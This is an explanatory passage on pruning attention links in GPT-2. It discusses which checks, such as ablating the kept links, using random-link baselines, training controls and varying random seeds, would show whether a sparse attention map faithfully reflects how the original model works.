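The experiment supports the conclusion that a model of the same size can predict short texts almost as well with very few links. It doesn't prove that 99.78% of GPT-2's links were useless, because the original model may have been using many of those links. Draye and colleagues go further and suggest that much of the computation in attention is redundant. Barez and colleagues, whose survey Draye co-wrote, suggest that many attention patterns may be redundant noise.

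### Checks that would narrow the gap

For an unchanged model, the most informative check is to remove the kept links and restore all the others. If the model still gives the same answer, it has another way to reach it. Barez and colleagues note that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, so a partial loss is the most likely result.

Pruning should also outperform simple alternatives that keep the same number of links, such as random links or a window plus the first few tokens. In MInference, using only the window and first tokens (the A-shape) cut the average score from 38.2 to 23.8, which shows that the choice of links mattered. If a plain window had done as well, an inspector would have learned very little from the selected links.

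Comparing the full next-token probabilities over the whole answer is stricter than matching two tokens. Comparing each head's output before and after pruning also helps, because large differences would show that the model reached its answer in another way. Researchers can then use new texts and paraphrases to check whether the same kinds of links remain. They can also select links by their effect on the answer instead of their attention scores. Barez and colleagues describe methods that learn which connections between a model's parts to remove. These methods usually find smaller circuits, but the results can change with the random starting point and training settings such as the learning rate.

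A retrained model needs a control given the same training without the penalty on links. The control would show how much of the change in heads came from further training alone. Training several sparse versions from different random starting points would show whether the same links remain each time. If they don't, the map reflects one of many possible solutions.

The most direct check is to take the links found in the sparse model, cut them in the original GPT-2, and compare the damage with that from cutting the same number of other links in the same heads. If cutting them does no more damage, the sparse map is a poor guide to how the original produced its answer.
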